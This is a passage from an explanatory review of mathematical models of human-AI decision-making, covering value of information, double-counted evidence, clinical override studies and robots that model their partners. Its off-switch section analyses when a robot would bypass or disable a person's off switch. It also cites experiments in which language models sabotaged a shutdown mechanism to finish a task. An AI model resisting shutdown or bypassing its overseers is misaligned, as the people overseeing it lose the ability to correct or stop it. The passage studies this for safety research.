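A model can answer related questions inconsistently even within one experiment. Marks and Vollberg also asked models how good or bad it would feel to win or lose various amounts. When the models rated each amount separately, nearly all of them rated gains as more intense than equal losses, the reverse of human loss aversion. Yet their choices largely lacked this asymmetry, and the ratings did not reliably explain those choices better than the amounts of money did. Both sets of questions were about the same few pounds, so the difference between a model's choices in a hypothetical lottery and its choices during a week of unsupervised work could be much larger.

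## Mathematical models of when a human and a machine decide better together

The dispatcher can use the machine's output as advice and make a risky choice herself, instead of handing it over. Several research groups have used mathematical models to work out when advice improves a person's decisions, and when the person and the machine together also decide better than the machine alone. They start from an ideal reasoner, for whom free advice does no harm on average. Real people can make worse decisions with advice, often because they misjudge how much it adds to what they already know.

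### Why free advice cannot hurt an ideal reasoner

Suppose the advisory system sends the message "clear" or "flood" every morning, and each message is right 80% of the time. As before, the river floods on half of all mornings, and the long road has a utility of 2 for the dispatcher. The river road has a utility of √10 ≈ 3.16 if it is clear and 0 if it is flooded. After "clear", the river road has an expected utility of 0.8 × 3.16 = 2.53, so she takes it. After "flood", its expected utility is only 0.63, so she takes the long road. The two messages are equally common, so her expected utility averages 2.26, compared with 2 without advice. The difference of 0.26 is the value of the information.

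If the messages were right only 60% of the time, the river road would be worth 1.90 after "clear". She would take the long road whichever message she got, so the information would be worth zero. Its value can't be negative, because she can always ignore the messages.

The statistician I. J. Good published a short general proof in 1967. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, traces the argument back to an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by the Polish philosopher Janina Hosiasson. The proof rests on one inequality:

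Σₘ maxₐ g(m, a) ≥ maxₐ Σₘ g(m, a)

Here g(m, a) is the probability of message m multiplied by the expected utility of action a after that message. On the left, the agent picks the best action for each message, while on the right it picks one action for all messages. The left side can't be smaller, because the agent could still pick that one action after every message.

In *The Value of Knowledge*, Skyrms identifies the proof's implicit assumptions. The information must cost nothing, and getting it must not change the situation. His example of a test that does change the situation comes from a comedy film in which Costello has to keep a match dry and uses it up by lighting it to check. The agent must also be certain that it will draw the right conclusion from the information and then choose the best action.

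Freedom to ignore the advice matters too. If the depot's rules forced the dispatcher to obey messages that are right 60% of the time, she would average 1.95, less than the 2 she gets with no system at all. *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* (2026) proves a similar result for agents who have only a range of probabilities, such as a dispatcher who can say only that the chance of a flood is between 30% and 70%. *Can free evidence be bad?* shows that Good's theorem does not hold in general for such agents. The guarantee also fails in some games, according to *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025). For example, a haulier might raise his price if he knows that the dispatcher has seen the forecast.

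A recommendation is less useful than the probability behind it when the adviser has different values. The risk-neutral system sometimes recommends the river road when the chance of getting through is too low for the dispatcher, so she can't tell from the recommendation alone whether the chance is high enough for her.

### The value of new information minus the cost of misusing it

Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, drop the assumption that the person uses the advice perfectly. They prove that

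benefit of advice = value of its new information − penalty for misuse

The benefit is how much the person's average error falls compared with deciding alone. The value of the new information is how much the error would fall if the person combined both sources perfectly. The penalty measures how far the person's actual decisions are from those perfect ones. If the penalty is larger than the value, the person would do better without the advice. The equation holds for squared error and some other standard measures.

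The value of a machine's information depends on what the person already knows, so the machine's own test score can be a poor guide to it. Amin and colleagues give the example of a disease that affects one person in a thousand. A doctor and a machine each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people. A flag from one of them, without knowing the other's result, means a 6.5% chance of disease. If their evidence is independent, flags from both mean an 83.1% chance. If treatment makes sense only above 50%, neither source alone would ever justify it, so each is valuable only in combination with the other. By contrast, a machine that reads the same X-ray in the same way as an expert may score well and still add almost nothing to what the expert knows.

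*Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) uses the ideal reasoner's result as an upper bound on what anyone could achieve with the same signals. Explanations and better screen design can bring people closer to that bound, but they cannot raise the value of the information itself.

### Counting the same evidence twice

Amin and colleagues study in detail a kind of misuse called correlation neglect, which means treating two sources as independent when both draw on the same evidence. They cite an experiment with radiologists as part of the evidence that people do this.

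Suppose the dispatcher estimates the river's height from gauge readings, each with an independent error of variance 1, and has no other information. She averages two readings, r₁ and r₂, which halves the variance to 0.50. The system then reports a height that, unknown to her, is based only on r₂. She treats the report as a third reading and averages all three, so r₂ counts twice. Her estimate is now (r₁ + 2r₂)/3, which has a variance of (1 + 4)/9 = 0.56. It is less accurate than before, but she believes its variance has fallen to 0.33.

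If the system has also seen a third gauge, it reports the average of r₂ and r₃. She gives this the same weight as her own average, so her estimate is (r₁ + 2r₂ + r₃)/4, with a variance of 6/16 = 0.375. She still double-counts r₂, but adding r₃ improves her estimate more than the double-counting worsens it. An ideal reasoner would weight the three readings equally and get a variance of 0.33.

| What the system has seen | Value of new information | Penalty for misuse | Benefit |
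|---|---|---|---|
| One of her two gauges | 0 | 0.056 | −0.056 |
| One of her gauges and a new one | 0.167 | 0.042 | 0.125 |

In the lower row, the system and the dispatcher each have a variance of 0.50 alone. Their joint variance of 0.375 is lower, so the pair shows complementarity despite her mistake.

The same arithmetic works for any number of readings. Suppose she has h readings and the system has a, and a share λ of the system's readings are ones she already has. This share is the overlap. Her variance with advice is

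(h + a + 2λa) / (h + a)²

This is lower than her variance alone, 1/h, whenever a is greater than (2λ − 1)h. When the overlap λ is below one half, even a system with few readings helps her. Above one half, the system needs enough readings to offset the double-counting. If she has ten readings and three-quarters of the system's readings are also hers, the system needs more than five to help her. With four, her variance rises from 0.100 to 0.102, and with eight it falls to 0.093.

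### Three patterns as the machine improves

Amin and colleagues argue that overlap depends mostly on the field of work. A machine that gathers more evidence at random from the same pool picks up new and familiar evidence in roughly constant proportions, but the overlap changes if the machine gets new sensors or people start looking at different things. Amin and colleagues therefore hold the overlap fixed and ask what happens as the machine becomes more precise, where precision is one divided by the error variance.

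The model also includes prior knowledge, such as the usual height of the river in April. In the table, this knowledge is as precise as the person's own evidence. The thresholds follow from the paper's formulas, and each one is the machine's precision as a multiple of the person's.

| Overlap | Person alone is best | Person with machine is best | Machine alone is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | Never | Up to 1.55 | Above 1.55 |
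| 67% | Up to 0.68 | 0.68 to 1.10 | Above 1.10 |
| 85% | Up to 1 | Never | Above 1 |

At low overlap, even a weak machine helps, but once it is good enough it does better without the person. At medium overlap, a weak machine does harm, a better one helps, and a very good one should work alone. At high overlap (above 75% here), the pair is never the best choice. This last pattern occurs only if the person has prior knowledge, because double-counting does harm by making her give that knowledge too little weight.

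In all three rows, the machine ends up working alone. Amin and colleagues conclude that automation is inevitable if machines keep improving while people keep misusing them in the same way. If people combined the evidence perfectly, people and machines together would always do better than the machine alone.

The word "inevitable" is too strong even for their model, in which the machine draws on a limited pool of evidence and may run out before it can do better alone. Suppose the dispatcher has ten readings and the system can get only ten, two of which she also has. When the system has used all ten, each estimate has a variance of 0.10, but combining them lowers it to 0.06, even though she counts the shared readings twice. With the same proportion of overlap, the system would need about 33 readings to do better alone. The machine does better alone only if it can get enough evidence, so a person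 who knows things it cannot observe may remain useful indefinitely.

### When nobody knows how good the machine is

The dispatcher in these examples knows how accurate the machine is and misjudges only the overlap. In *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, Byun and Wilder (2026) consider someone who reasons perfectly but doesn't know the machine's accuracy, such as a scientist who asks a new language model to predict an experiment's result. They look for a way to use the machine's answers that never makes her less accurate on average, as long as its accuracy is within the range she considers possible.

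Such a method exists when

γ < δ × e

where γ is the largest plausible covariance between her errors and the machine's, δ is the smallest plausible covariance between the machine's answers and the truth, and e is the share of the variation in her own judgements that is error. Covariance measures how far two quantities move together. If her errors and the machine's are unrelated or tend to go in opposite directions, any machine with some link to the truth will help. If they tend to make the same mistakes, the room for a guaranteed gain depends on how bad she is. For δ = 0.4, γ must be below 0.2 when half of her variation is error, but below 0.04 when only a tenth is. Byun and Wilder therefore see a guaranteed gain with shared errors as closer to automation than to complementarity.

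In this cautious method, the person adjusts her estimate slightly toward the part of the machine's answer that she could not have predicted from her own. For a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to fund a project, she changes her mind only if she would do so under every level of accuracy she considers possible.

In forecasts of 43 social science experiments, the errors of people and of OpenAI's GPT-5 had a correlation of 0.22. Asking GPT-5 to reason as a contrarian lowered the correlation to −0.34, and the combined forecast then had a mean squared error of 0.0049, compared with 0.0052 for the best use of the human forecasts alone. No other prompt made the correlation negative. On ForecastBench, a set of questions about future events, the correlation was 0.96. This correlation may be unreliable, because the human forecasts had a mean squared error of 0.51, worse than the 0.25 from answering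 50% to every yes-or-no question. Something in the data or the scoring may have affected both sets of forecasts.

### Counting overrides and adoptions

For decisions that are simply right or wrong, there is an exact condition for complementarity that requires no assumptions about how people think. In *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi consider a person who answers first, sees the machine's answer, and then makes a final decision. Suppose the person never departs from an answer that both gave. Then only disagreements matter, and each one ends in one of four ways:

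- In a correct override, the person was right and keeps that answer.
- In a wrong override, the person was wrong and keeps that answer.
- In a correct adoption, the person was wrong and switches to the machine's right answer.
- In a harmful adoption, the person was right and switches to the machine's wrong answer.

The pair is right when both agree on the right answer, and also in correct overrides and correct adoptions. The machine alone is right when both agree on the right answer, and also in correct adoptions and wrong overrides. Subtracting one total from the other leaves

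pair − machine = correct overrides − wrong overrides

The same subtraction for the person gives

pair − person = correct adoptions − harmful adoptions

So the pair beats the machine if correct overrides outnumber wrong ones, and beats the person if correct adoptions outnumber harmful ones.

Suppose that in 100 cases the person and the machine are both right in 70 and both wrong in 5, only the person is right in 10, and only the machine is right in 15. Alone, the person gets 80 right and the machine 85. If the person correctly overrides the machine in 8 of the 10 cases and correctly adopts its answer in 12 of the 15, the pair gets 70 + 8 + 12 = 90 right. With 3 correct overrides and 11 correct adoptions, the pair gets 84 right. This is better than the person alone but worse than the machine alone, because the person wrongly overrides the machine in 4 cases and correctly overrides it in only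 3.

To beat the machine in this example, the person has to settle more than 15 of the 25 disagreements (60%) correctly. The required share rises as the machine becomes more accurate relative to the person. If the machine alone were right in 24 of the 25, the person would have to settle all 25 correctly. This condition only counts correct decisions, so it doesn't help the person tell a good override from a bad one.

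### Seven clinical studies and the dominance trap

Campagner and colleagues applied the condition to seven studies in which clinicians made a diagnosis, saw an AI's answer and then decided. Five of the studies used simulated AI systems, and the other two, the X-ray and colorectal studies, used real ones.

| Task | Clinicians | AI | Together | Correct / wrong overrides | Correct / harmful adoptions |
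|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | 76% | 80% | 77% | 202 / 238 | 46 / 21 |
| ECG | 59% | 70% | 66% | 71 / 102 | 71 / 12 |
| Spinal X-ray | 79% | 78% | 88% | 45 / 9 | 38 / 5 |
| Endoscopy: bleeding risk | 73% | 83% | 78% | 410 / 649 | 376 / 75 |
| Endoscopy: inflammation | 78% | 81% | 80% | 336 / 350 | 184 / 61 |
| Endoscopy: colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | 494 / 345 | 174 / 141 |
| Endoscopy: colorectal lesions | 77% | 73% | 80% | 954 / 251 | 827 / 540 |

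The AI improved the clinicians' accuracy in all seven studies, but the pair was more accurate than either alone only in the X-ray, colitis and colorectal studies. In the other four, the AI was more accurate than the clinicians, who overrode it wrongly more often than correctly. Campagner and colleagues call this a "dominance trap" and suggest that when a machine is clearly better, people rely on it too much and stop catching its mistakes.

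The counts point to a different explanation, that these clinicians were more stubborn than deferential. Across the four studies, when the clinician was initially right and the AI was wrong, the clinician switched to the AI's answer only 14% of the time (169 of 1,188 cases). When the clinician was initially wrong and the AI was right, the clinician did not switch 66% of the time (1,339 of 2,016). The AI was right in 63% of the disagreements, so the clinicians had to resolve more than 63% correctly to beat it. They resolved 53% correctly, little better than chance.

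A better machine makes complementarity harder, because it leaves fewer errors for people to catch. But these four groups needed to accept more advice, so the remedy for deference, which is to question advice more, would not have suited them. Deference may still be a problem elsewhere. All seven studies made clinicians commit to an answer before they saw the AI's, which probably made them more attached to their own. None of the studies shows how years of working with a good system would affect clinicians.

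The colitis study shows that a human and an AI can decide better together even when the human relies on the AI poorly. When only the AI was right, clinicians rejected its answer about twice as often as they accepted it. But their correct overrides outnumbered their wrong ones, and the pair did slightly better than either the clinicians or the AI alone.

The X-ray study needs a broader version of the condition, because the orthopedists sometimes changed an answer that they and the AI had both given. In 10 of 288 decisions they turned a shared mistake into a right answer, and in 16 they did the reverse. They lost a net 6 correct decisions this way but gained 36 from overrides, so they made 30 more correct decisions than the AI.

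### Why choosing between two answers may never count as complementarity

Ferrario (2026) proves in *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* that a person who always chooses either their own answer or the machine's can't achieve complementarity, however well they choose. This seems to contradict the example of the pair that scored 90 when the person alone scored 80 and the machine alone scored 85.

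The two results use different benchmarks. Campagner and colleagues compare the pair with whichever of the two is more accurate over all the cases, so their benchmark is 85. Ferrario compares it with the better answer in each case. At least one answer was right in 95 of the 100 cases, so his benchmark is 95. Someone who picks one of the two answers in each case can equal that score but never exceed it, because the error of the chosen answer can't be smaller than the smaller of the two errors, either in a single case or on average.

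Ferrario considers both benchmarks legitimate. A hospital deciding whether to replace a doctor with a machine has to compare the pair with each of them working alone, so it needs the benchmark of 85. Nobody could reach 95 without knowing in advance who was right each time, but it is useful as a ceiling. It shows that the pair, with 90 right, achieved half of the possible improvement over the machine. Ferrario argues that comparison with the ceiling matters most where individual errors are serious, because a good average can hide cases in which someone discarded a right answer.

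To beat Ferrario's benchmark, the pair has to produce an answer that neither gave. This is easier with quantities than with probabilities. If the person estimates 8, the machine estimates 12 and the truth is 10, the average is better than either estimate. But if the person gives a 70% chance of rain, the machine gives 90% and it rains, any compromise is worse than the machine's 90%. Ferrario proves that no rule that stays between the two probabilities can beat the benchmark in yes-or-no problems under the usual scoring methods. A rule that goes beyond both can, as in the rare disease example, where two flags that each indicate a 6.5% chance of disease separately can indicate 83.1% together.

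### No free lunch for calibrated forecasters

A forecaster is calibrated if events happen as often as they predict. For example, it rains on 80% of the days when they give an 80% chance of rain. *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (Peng et al., 2024) proves that following the more confident of two calibrated forecasters can produce worse predictions than either forecaster alone. A made-up record of 130 days on the river road shows how this can happen.

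| Days | Dispatcher's chance of a clear road | System's chance of a clear road | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 80% | 80% | Clear |
| 20 | 80% | 33% | Flooded |
| 20 | 33% | 80% | Flooded |
| 10 | 33% | 33% | Clear |

Both forecasters are calibrated. Each gave an 80% chance of a clear day on 100 days, of which 80 were clear, and a 33% chance on the other 30, of which 10 were clear. Each alone predicts the right outcome on 100 of the 130 days. Whenever they disagree, the one who says 80% is more confident and is wrong, so following the more confident forecaster gives the right prediction on only 80 days. Averaging the two probabilities gives 57% on the days they disagree and leads to the same mistakes.

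The theorem covers every fixed rule that turns the two probabilities into a yes or a no. The only rules that never do worse than the less accurate forecaster are those that always follow the same forecaster, except possibly when the other is completely certain. A 95% forecast is not certain enough for this exception, because a forecaster who is calibrated over all days may still be badly wrong on the days when the two disagree.

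Peng and colleagues point out two ways to avoid this problem. The first is to combine forecasters whose errors are independent, which is safer. For example, three independent jurors who are each right 60% of the time reach the right verdict by majority vote 65% of the time. Independence is hard to ensure when a person and a machine look at the same case. The second is to learn from a record of what happened when the forecasters agreed and disagreed. Anyone who had studied the table would predict a flood on every day of disagreement and be right on 120 of the 130 days.

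The theorem rules out only a guarantee of success. The invented record is contrived, and many real combinations of human and machine work. The rule in the theorem also uses only the two probabilities, whereas a doctor who disagrees with a machine can examine the patient again.

### Effort, deadlines, learning and unequal errors

Most of these models measure accuracy but leave out the effort of paying attention. The philosopher Wheeler describes a common Bayesian view that apparent exceptions to Good's theorem involve a hidden drawback to learning. When reading evidence takes effort, people stop once they feel sure enough. *Decision Theory with Resource-Bounded Agents* (2013) shows that two people who receive the same evidence in the same order can therefore reach opposite conclusions, because one started closer to the point of stopping. A machine's answer might have the same effect if it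 comes first and makes the person feel sure enough to stop looking.

Advice can also save effort without changing a decision, and counting right answers doesn't measure that benefit. The 2013 paper gives the example of the first 20 digits of a safe's combination. Knowing them makes the safe much easier to open, but the standard calculation gives them no value because they reveal nothing about the secret inside.

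The effort of checking alerts also links cases that the models treat separately. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) describes a widely used hospital warning system for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In one evaluation, the system missed 67% of the patients with sepsis yet raised alerts for 18% of all patients. Staff who get that many alerts may stop reading them carefully, so false alerts can make later correct ones less useful.

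None of these models accounts for the time available to decide, either. A driver with two seconds to react can't weigh how much evidence the car's warning shares with her own view of the road. She may brake whenever the warning sounds, and the quality of the joint decision then depends on whether that habit is a good one.

The person in Amin and colleagues' model never learns. Someone who regularly sees the outcomes might notice that the machine tends to repeat what she already knows, which would shrink the penalty. Amin and colleagues leave such learning to future work. What a person has learned can also go out of date, and they cite research in which an update that made an AI more accurate could make the team worse, because people relied on the AI too much.

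Counts of right answers also treat all errors alike. In the earlier example, the pair scored 90 and the machine 85. The machine's 15 errors might all be false alarms, while the pair's 10 errors might be seven of the same false alarms and three cancers missed because the human wrongly overrode the machine. If each false alarm carries a penalty of 1 and each missed cancer a penalty of 10, the pair's penalties total 37 and the machine's total 15. Patients would then be better off with the machine, even though the pair is more accurate. Byun and Wilder's model of yes-or-no decisions includes a penalty for acting, and the general form of Amin and colleagues' model allows for unequal errors, but their results on overlap use squared error, which treats overestimates and underestimates of the same size as equally bad.

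## Machines that predict a fallible human partner

The models in the previous section describe how well a person uses a fixed machine. A machine can also use a model of the person, including the person's likely mistakes, to choose its own actions. For example, if the depot's advisory system learned that the dispatcher turns down most gambles, it could have the light truck loaded before she asked for it. The evidence on such machines comes from game theory, simulations and small user studies.

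### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, asked when a robot has a reason to let a person switch it off. The robot is considering an action. The person knows the action's value to them, but the robot can only estimate it. The robot can act without consulting the person, switch itself off (which is worth 0), or announce the action and wait for the person to allow it or switch the robot off. The robot's only goal is to maximise the person's utility.

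Suppose the action is equally likely to be worth +10 or −6. Acting at once yields 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 6 = 2 on average. If the robot waits for a person who never errs, the action goes ahead only when it is good, which yields 0.5 × 10 = 5. If the person gives the wrong verdict 20% of the time, waiting yields 0.5 × 0.8 × 10 − 0.5 × 0.2 × 6 = 3.4. For an error rate e, waiting yields 5 − 8e, which is less than acting at once yields when e is above 37.5%.

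The robot also has to be uncertain about what the action is worth. The table compares this action with one that the robot is sure is worth 2. Acting at once yields 2 in both cases.

| Person's error rate | Waiting, if the action is worth +10 or −6 | Waiting, if the action is surely worth 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5 | 2 |
| 20% | 3.4 | 1.6 |
| 40% | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| 50% | 1 | 1 |

If a person can judge perfectly whether a robot's action is good, waiting for their verdict is never worse than acting or switching off, however the robot estimates the action's value. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare their proof to the theorem that free information cannot hurt an ideal reasoner, since the verdict is free information about the action. But a robot that is already sure of the value gains nothing from the verdict, and any chance that the person will err gives it a reason to bypass them.

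They also analysed a noisy-rational person, who errs less often when more is at stake. If the robot's estimate of the value follows a bell curve with average μ and variance σ², then

gain from waiting = σ² × S − |μ| × C

Here S is how steeply the person's chance of approving the action rises with its value, averaged over the robot's estimate, and C is the chance that the person overrules the robot's best guess. If the person presses the switch at random, S is zero and waiting cannot help. Their example is a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool alone. The car has little uncertainty about what it should do, and the child's decision would reveal almost nothing about how well the car is driving, so it would be irresponsible to offer the child an off switch.

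A designer could make a robot wait more often by programming it to be less certain than its evidence warrants. In simulations, this lowered the value the robot produced, and the loss was greater when the robot had more actions to choose from.

### What the robot has to get right

The robot's decision depends on its estimate of human error, not the true rate. If the person errs 20% of the time but the robot estimates 40%, it acts at once and gives up 1.4 on average. If the true rate is 45% but the robot estimates 20%, it waits and gets an average of 1.4 instead of the 2 it would get by acting at once. Overestimating human error is the more worrying mistake, because the person also loses the chance to stop the robot.

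The argument also requires shared goals. Suppose a design flaw gives the robot a bonus of 3, worth nothing to the person, whenever the action goes ahead. By the robot's measure, acting at once then yields 5. Waiting for a person who errs 20% of the time yields 3.4 plus half the bonus, or 4.9, so the robot bypasses the person. If the person never erred, the robot would bypass them only if the bonus exceeded 6. A small flaw in the robot's goal is therefore more dangerous when the person is fallible.

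Real AI systems are not guaranteed to share their human partners' goals. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) cites experiments in which language models, including GPT-5 and Grok 4, sometimes sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to finish a task. These experiments do not refute the theorem, because the models were not built to meet its conditions.

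In the game, the robot can learn about the action's value only from the person's verdict. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a robot with another source of information might disable the switch, consult that source and then decide for itself.

*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) removes the bell curve and the noisy-rational formula. It allows any estimate of the value and lets the person's error rate differ between good and bad actions. In the example, if the person approves everything, waiting is worth 2, the same as acting, so the robot has no reason to bypass her. If she stops every bad action but also blocks 60% of the good ones, waiting is still worth 2 (0.4 × 5), and the robot has a reason to bypass her only if she blocks more than that. When the action is worth taking on average, the robot's reason to bypass the person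 is that she blocks too many good actions.

Benavoli and colleagues object that this model represents an irrational person as someone who tries to minimise her own utility. This matters little when there are only two options, since any mistake is then the worst choice available. Their stronger objection is that the robot never learns what the person wants. In their version, the person first reports some preferences, and the robot uses a machine-learning model to estimate her utilities from them. They prove that if she is boundedly rational, the robot will leave the decision to her only if it keeps track of its own uncertainty, which a model that gives just one best estimate of her utilities does not do. Even a robot that tracks its uncertainty may not leave the decision to her, because it may still judge her too unreliable.

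They also prove that a person can look unreliable without making any mistake. A dispatcher who must choose between food for one village and vaccines for another may be unable to compare the two and may answer differently on different days. The robot would treat this as error and have less reason to wait for her. They propose dropping the completeness axiom and letting people say that they cannot rank two options. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), where the results on uncertainty first appeared, leaves open what happens when the person and the robot interact repeatedly.

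### A robot that expects people to be cautious

If excessive caution makes a robot bypass people, it is useful to know whether a robot can predict caution. The noisy-rational formula cannot predict that most people will make the cautious choice when that choice has the lower average payoff. With two options, it gives the worse one at most a 50% chance of being chosen.

In *When Humans Aren't Optimal*, Kwon, Biyik and colleagues (2020) replaced the noisily rational model of people with prospect theory. They first asked 30 people online to imagine approaching a yellow light in a rental car. Running a red light would mean a $500 ticket, and stopping would mean a fine for returning the car late. The chance that the light would turn red was either 5% or 95%. Some questions had an eight-second limit and others had none. Participants were given either a percentage for the risk, a record such as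 19 red lights for 380 cars, or no figure at all.

Most people stopped in every condition, even at 5%, where accelerating was better on average. The deadline did not change this. Kwon and colleagues fitted both models to the answers and scored them by the logarithm of the gap between predicted and actual percentages, so lower is better. Prospect theory scored −5.7 and the noisy-rational formula −3.3. Prospect theory's whole advantage came from the 5% condition. When one option was far better, people chose it 93% of the time, so a robot would have little need for a theory of risk to predict their choices.

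The other task was building a tower of cups with a robot arm. A stable tower was worth 20 points and never fell. An unstable one was worth 105 points but collapsed 80% of the time, so it averaged 21 points. In an online survey of 50 people, a large majority preferred the stable tower. Prospect theory scored −8.7 and the noisy-rational formula scored −1.3.

These scores overstate how well the robot could predict new people, because Kwon and colleagues scored the tower models on the same choices they had fitted them to. Prospect theory also has six adjustable parameters, while the noisy-rational formula has one. The standard parameter values from 1992 give a 20% chance a weight of 0.26 and make 105 points worth 4.3 times as much as 20, so the unstable tower comes out 1.12 times as good as the stable one. A robot using those values would have wrongly predicted that most people would build the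 unstable tower. The result is better evidence for learning people's attitude to risk from their choices than for prospect theory itself.

Ten people then built towers with a real robot arm. After ten practice rounds, each person built one tower with each version of the robot. Participants built the stable tower in 75% of trials. The noisy-rational robot predicted the unstable one and often reached for a cup that its partner wanted, so it had to stop and plan a new movement. With the prospect-theory robot, people finished sooner and the arm travelled a shorter distance, which Kwon and colleagues used as a measure of safety. Both differences were statistically significant. People also rated the work with this robot as more efficient, but their preference for it was not quite statistically significant.

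The arm thus improved joint performance by helping people do what they had already chosen, which saved time and reduced interference. A robot programmed to expect the stable tower every time would probably have done about as well. The arm also had the exact points and odds, which a robot in a warehouse or on a road would have to estimate.

### The cost of assuming the wrong attitude

A robot that models its partner's attitude to risk can get it wrong. Mason Smith and Wenlong Zhang measured the effects of such errors in a study summarised in *ToM4AI 2025*, a workshop volume edited by Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2025). They trained one robot to work with risk-averse partners and another to work with risk-seeking ones. Their analysis covered 38 people, who each played seven games in which the team had to chase a target and could take risks. The experimenters warned of a high chance of a large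 penalty to make people cautious, and described a low chance of a small one to make them bold.

Teams with a mismatched robot earned less, completed fewer tasks and took longer. Cautious people ended up in teams that took more risks, and bold people in teams that took fewer. People also rated the mismatched robot as less trustworthy, and their trust fell over time.

Smith and Zhang excluded eight people who did not respond to the warnings as intended, and real partners will include many like them. The remaining participants had been given a belief about the penalties, and such a belief may affect behaviour differently from a lasting dislike of risk. The study also compared robots with right and wrong models of a person's risk attitude, but did not test a robot that ignored risk attitudes. Its results therefore cannot be used to determine how often a robot must identify the attitude correctly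 for modelling it to be worthwhile.

One remedy is for the robot to infer its partner's attitude to risk as they work together. *Risk-Sensitive Theory of Mind* describes an agent that does this, and reports that it coordinated better with its partners than an agent that assumed they were rational. However, the partners were simulated, and a simulated partner's stable attitude to risk is easier to infer than a person's, which may change after a near miss.

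### Estimating how a person reasons about the robot

When a person and a robot steer the same machine, the robot also has to predict how the person will adjust to its help. *Adaptive Shared Control with Online Bounded-Rational Human Behavior Estimation* (Ascencio Trejo, Pieters and Alcan, 2026) estimates this while the two are working. The method uses a series of reasoning levels. At the lowest level, the person steers as if the robot were absent, and the robot responds as well as possible to that person. A person one level up responds to that robot, and so on for five levels. Before the task begins, a computer works out how a person or robot at each level would steer.

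During the task, the robot compares the machine's actual movement with the movement a person at each level would have produced. It adds up the errors for each level and gives higher probabilities to levels with smaller totals. It updates these probabilities at least ten times a second, then chooses the control input with the lowest expected cost across all five levels.

In one simulation, the method's cost was 40% lower than that of responding only to the most likely level, and 27.5% lower than that of averaging the stored responses. The robot used much less effort, but the simulated person used 4% to 8% more. In another simulation, a person pushed the end of a two-jointed arm while the robot turned the joints. The method's cost was 11, against more than 220,000 for either alternative. A gap that wide is better evidence that the alternatives handled this arm badly than that the method would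 do well against a good rival.

The estimates were less precise. In one test with the arm, the simulated person was at level three with a probability of 83%. After a minute, the robot still estimated this probability at only 36%, although it correctly ranked level three as the most likely.

The tests used only simulated people. All their behaviour came from the five levels stored in the robot, so the tests could not include a tired operator who fits none of them. The method also assumes that the robot knows the person's goal and that the goal never changes.

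### Training agents to expect lapses

Another approach prepares the machine for partners who may not do their part, without modelling the person in detail. Agents that learn a task together often divide it so that one does the work and the other stays idle. If two agents that have both learned to stay idle are then paired, they fail at the task.

In *Training Generalizable Collaborative Agents via Strategic Risk Aversion*, Qu, Lanzetti and colleagues (2026) train each agent against a simulated adversary that takes its partner's place. The adversary tries to lower the agent's score but is penalised for straying far from the partner's usual behaviour. This makes the agent risk-averse about its partner's behaviour, whereas risk aversion usually concerns chance events such as floods.

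One of their examples shows why this discourages resting. Two agents each receive 1 if at least one of them works, and each agent that works loses 0.4. If the partner works 90% of the time, resting yields 0.9 on average and working yields 0.6, so the agent rests. A cautious agent that prepares for a partner who works only half the time expects 0.5 from resting, so it works.

Caution can even improve the average result. In another example, two robots push an object that needs a total force of 1. Each robot's penalty is half the square of its own force plus half the square of any shortfall in the total. Without risk aversion, each pushes with an average force of one-third, and its average penalty is 0.111, excluding a fixed amount due to random variation. With moderate risk aversion, the average force rises to 0.4 and the penalty falls to 0.100. As risk aversion approaches the model's upper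 limit, the force approaches one-half and the penalty rises toward 0.125.

In a simplified version of the cooking game Overcooked, an agent ended up resting in all 30 runs of standard training, while risk-averse training led both agents to contribute. In a game of tag, risk-averse agents did slightly worse with the partners they had trained with but much better with new ones. Qu and colleagues also trained pairs of small language models to debate school mathematics problems. Compared with standard training, risk-averse training raised the share of problems that both models answered correctly by 1.7 to 13.8 percentage points, depending on the pair.

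All the partners in these tests were software. The method may suit people too, since human partners also have lapses that nobody can predict in detail. But a person might do less when the machine does more of the work, and none of these tests could detect that.

### Confident misreadings

All of these machines can draw a firm conclusion from a wrong model of the person. Suppose the depot's system uses the noisy-rational formula to learn how reliable the dispatcher is, and counts each crate as one unit of utility. She takes the long road on twenty mornings in a row, although it delivers fewer crates on average. The formula never gives the option with the lower average more than an even chance, so the best fit is β = 0, or random choice. With that estimate, a robot in the off-switch game would have no reason to wait for her verdict, even though she chose consistently and for a good reason.

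The machine may also mistake how a person weighs probabilities for what the person values. If someone treats a 1% chance of a collision as if it were 4%, a robot that assumes accurate weighting will infer that the person dislikes collisions four times as much as they do. It will then be far too cautious when the chance of a collision is substantial. *Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes* (Tung, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports preliminary robot navigation experiments in which a learner based on prospect theory recovered the preferences of risk-sensitive users much better than one based on expected utility. That advantage is likely to be smaller for users whose choices follow neither theory.

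A robot can misread what a person wants even when the person makes no mistakes. The off-switch game is a simple case of an assistance game, in which a person and a robot pursue a goal that only the person knows and the robot has to infer from the person's actions. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) gives an example with building blocks. Two blocks are already stacked, and the person wants one of two shapes, A or L. The next block has to go at the side for shape A, but it can go at the side or on top for shape L.

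The robot assumes that the person works as if alone and picks at random between equally good moves. A block at the side is then certain if the goal is A and has a 50% chance if the goal is L. If the robot starts with a probability b that the goal is A, seeing a block at the side raises this to

2b / (1 + b)

For b = 0.3 the result is 0.46, so the robot still considers L more likely and places the last block accordingly. A block on top would have made it certain of L. A person who wants A therefore cannot stop the robot from building L. This happens whenever b starts below one-third, and assuming a more rational person does not help.

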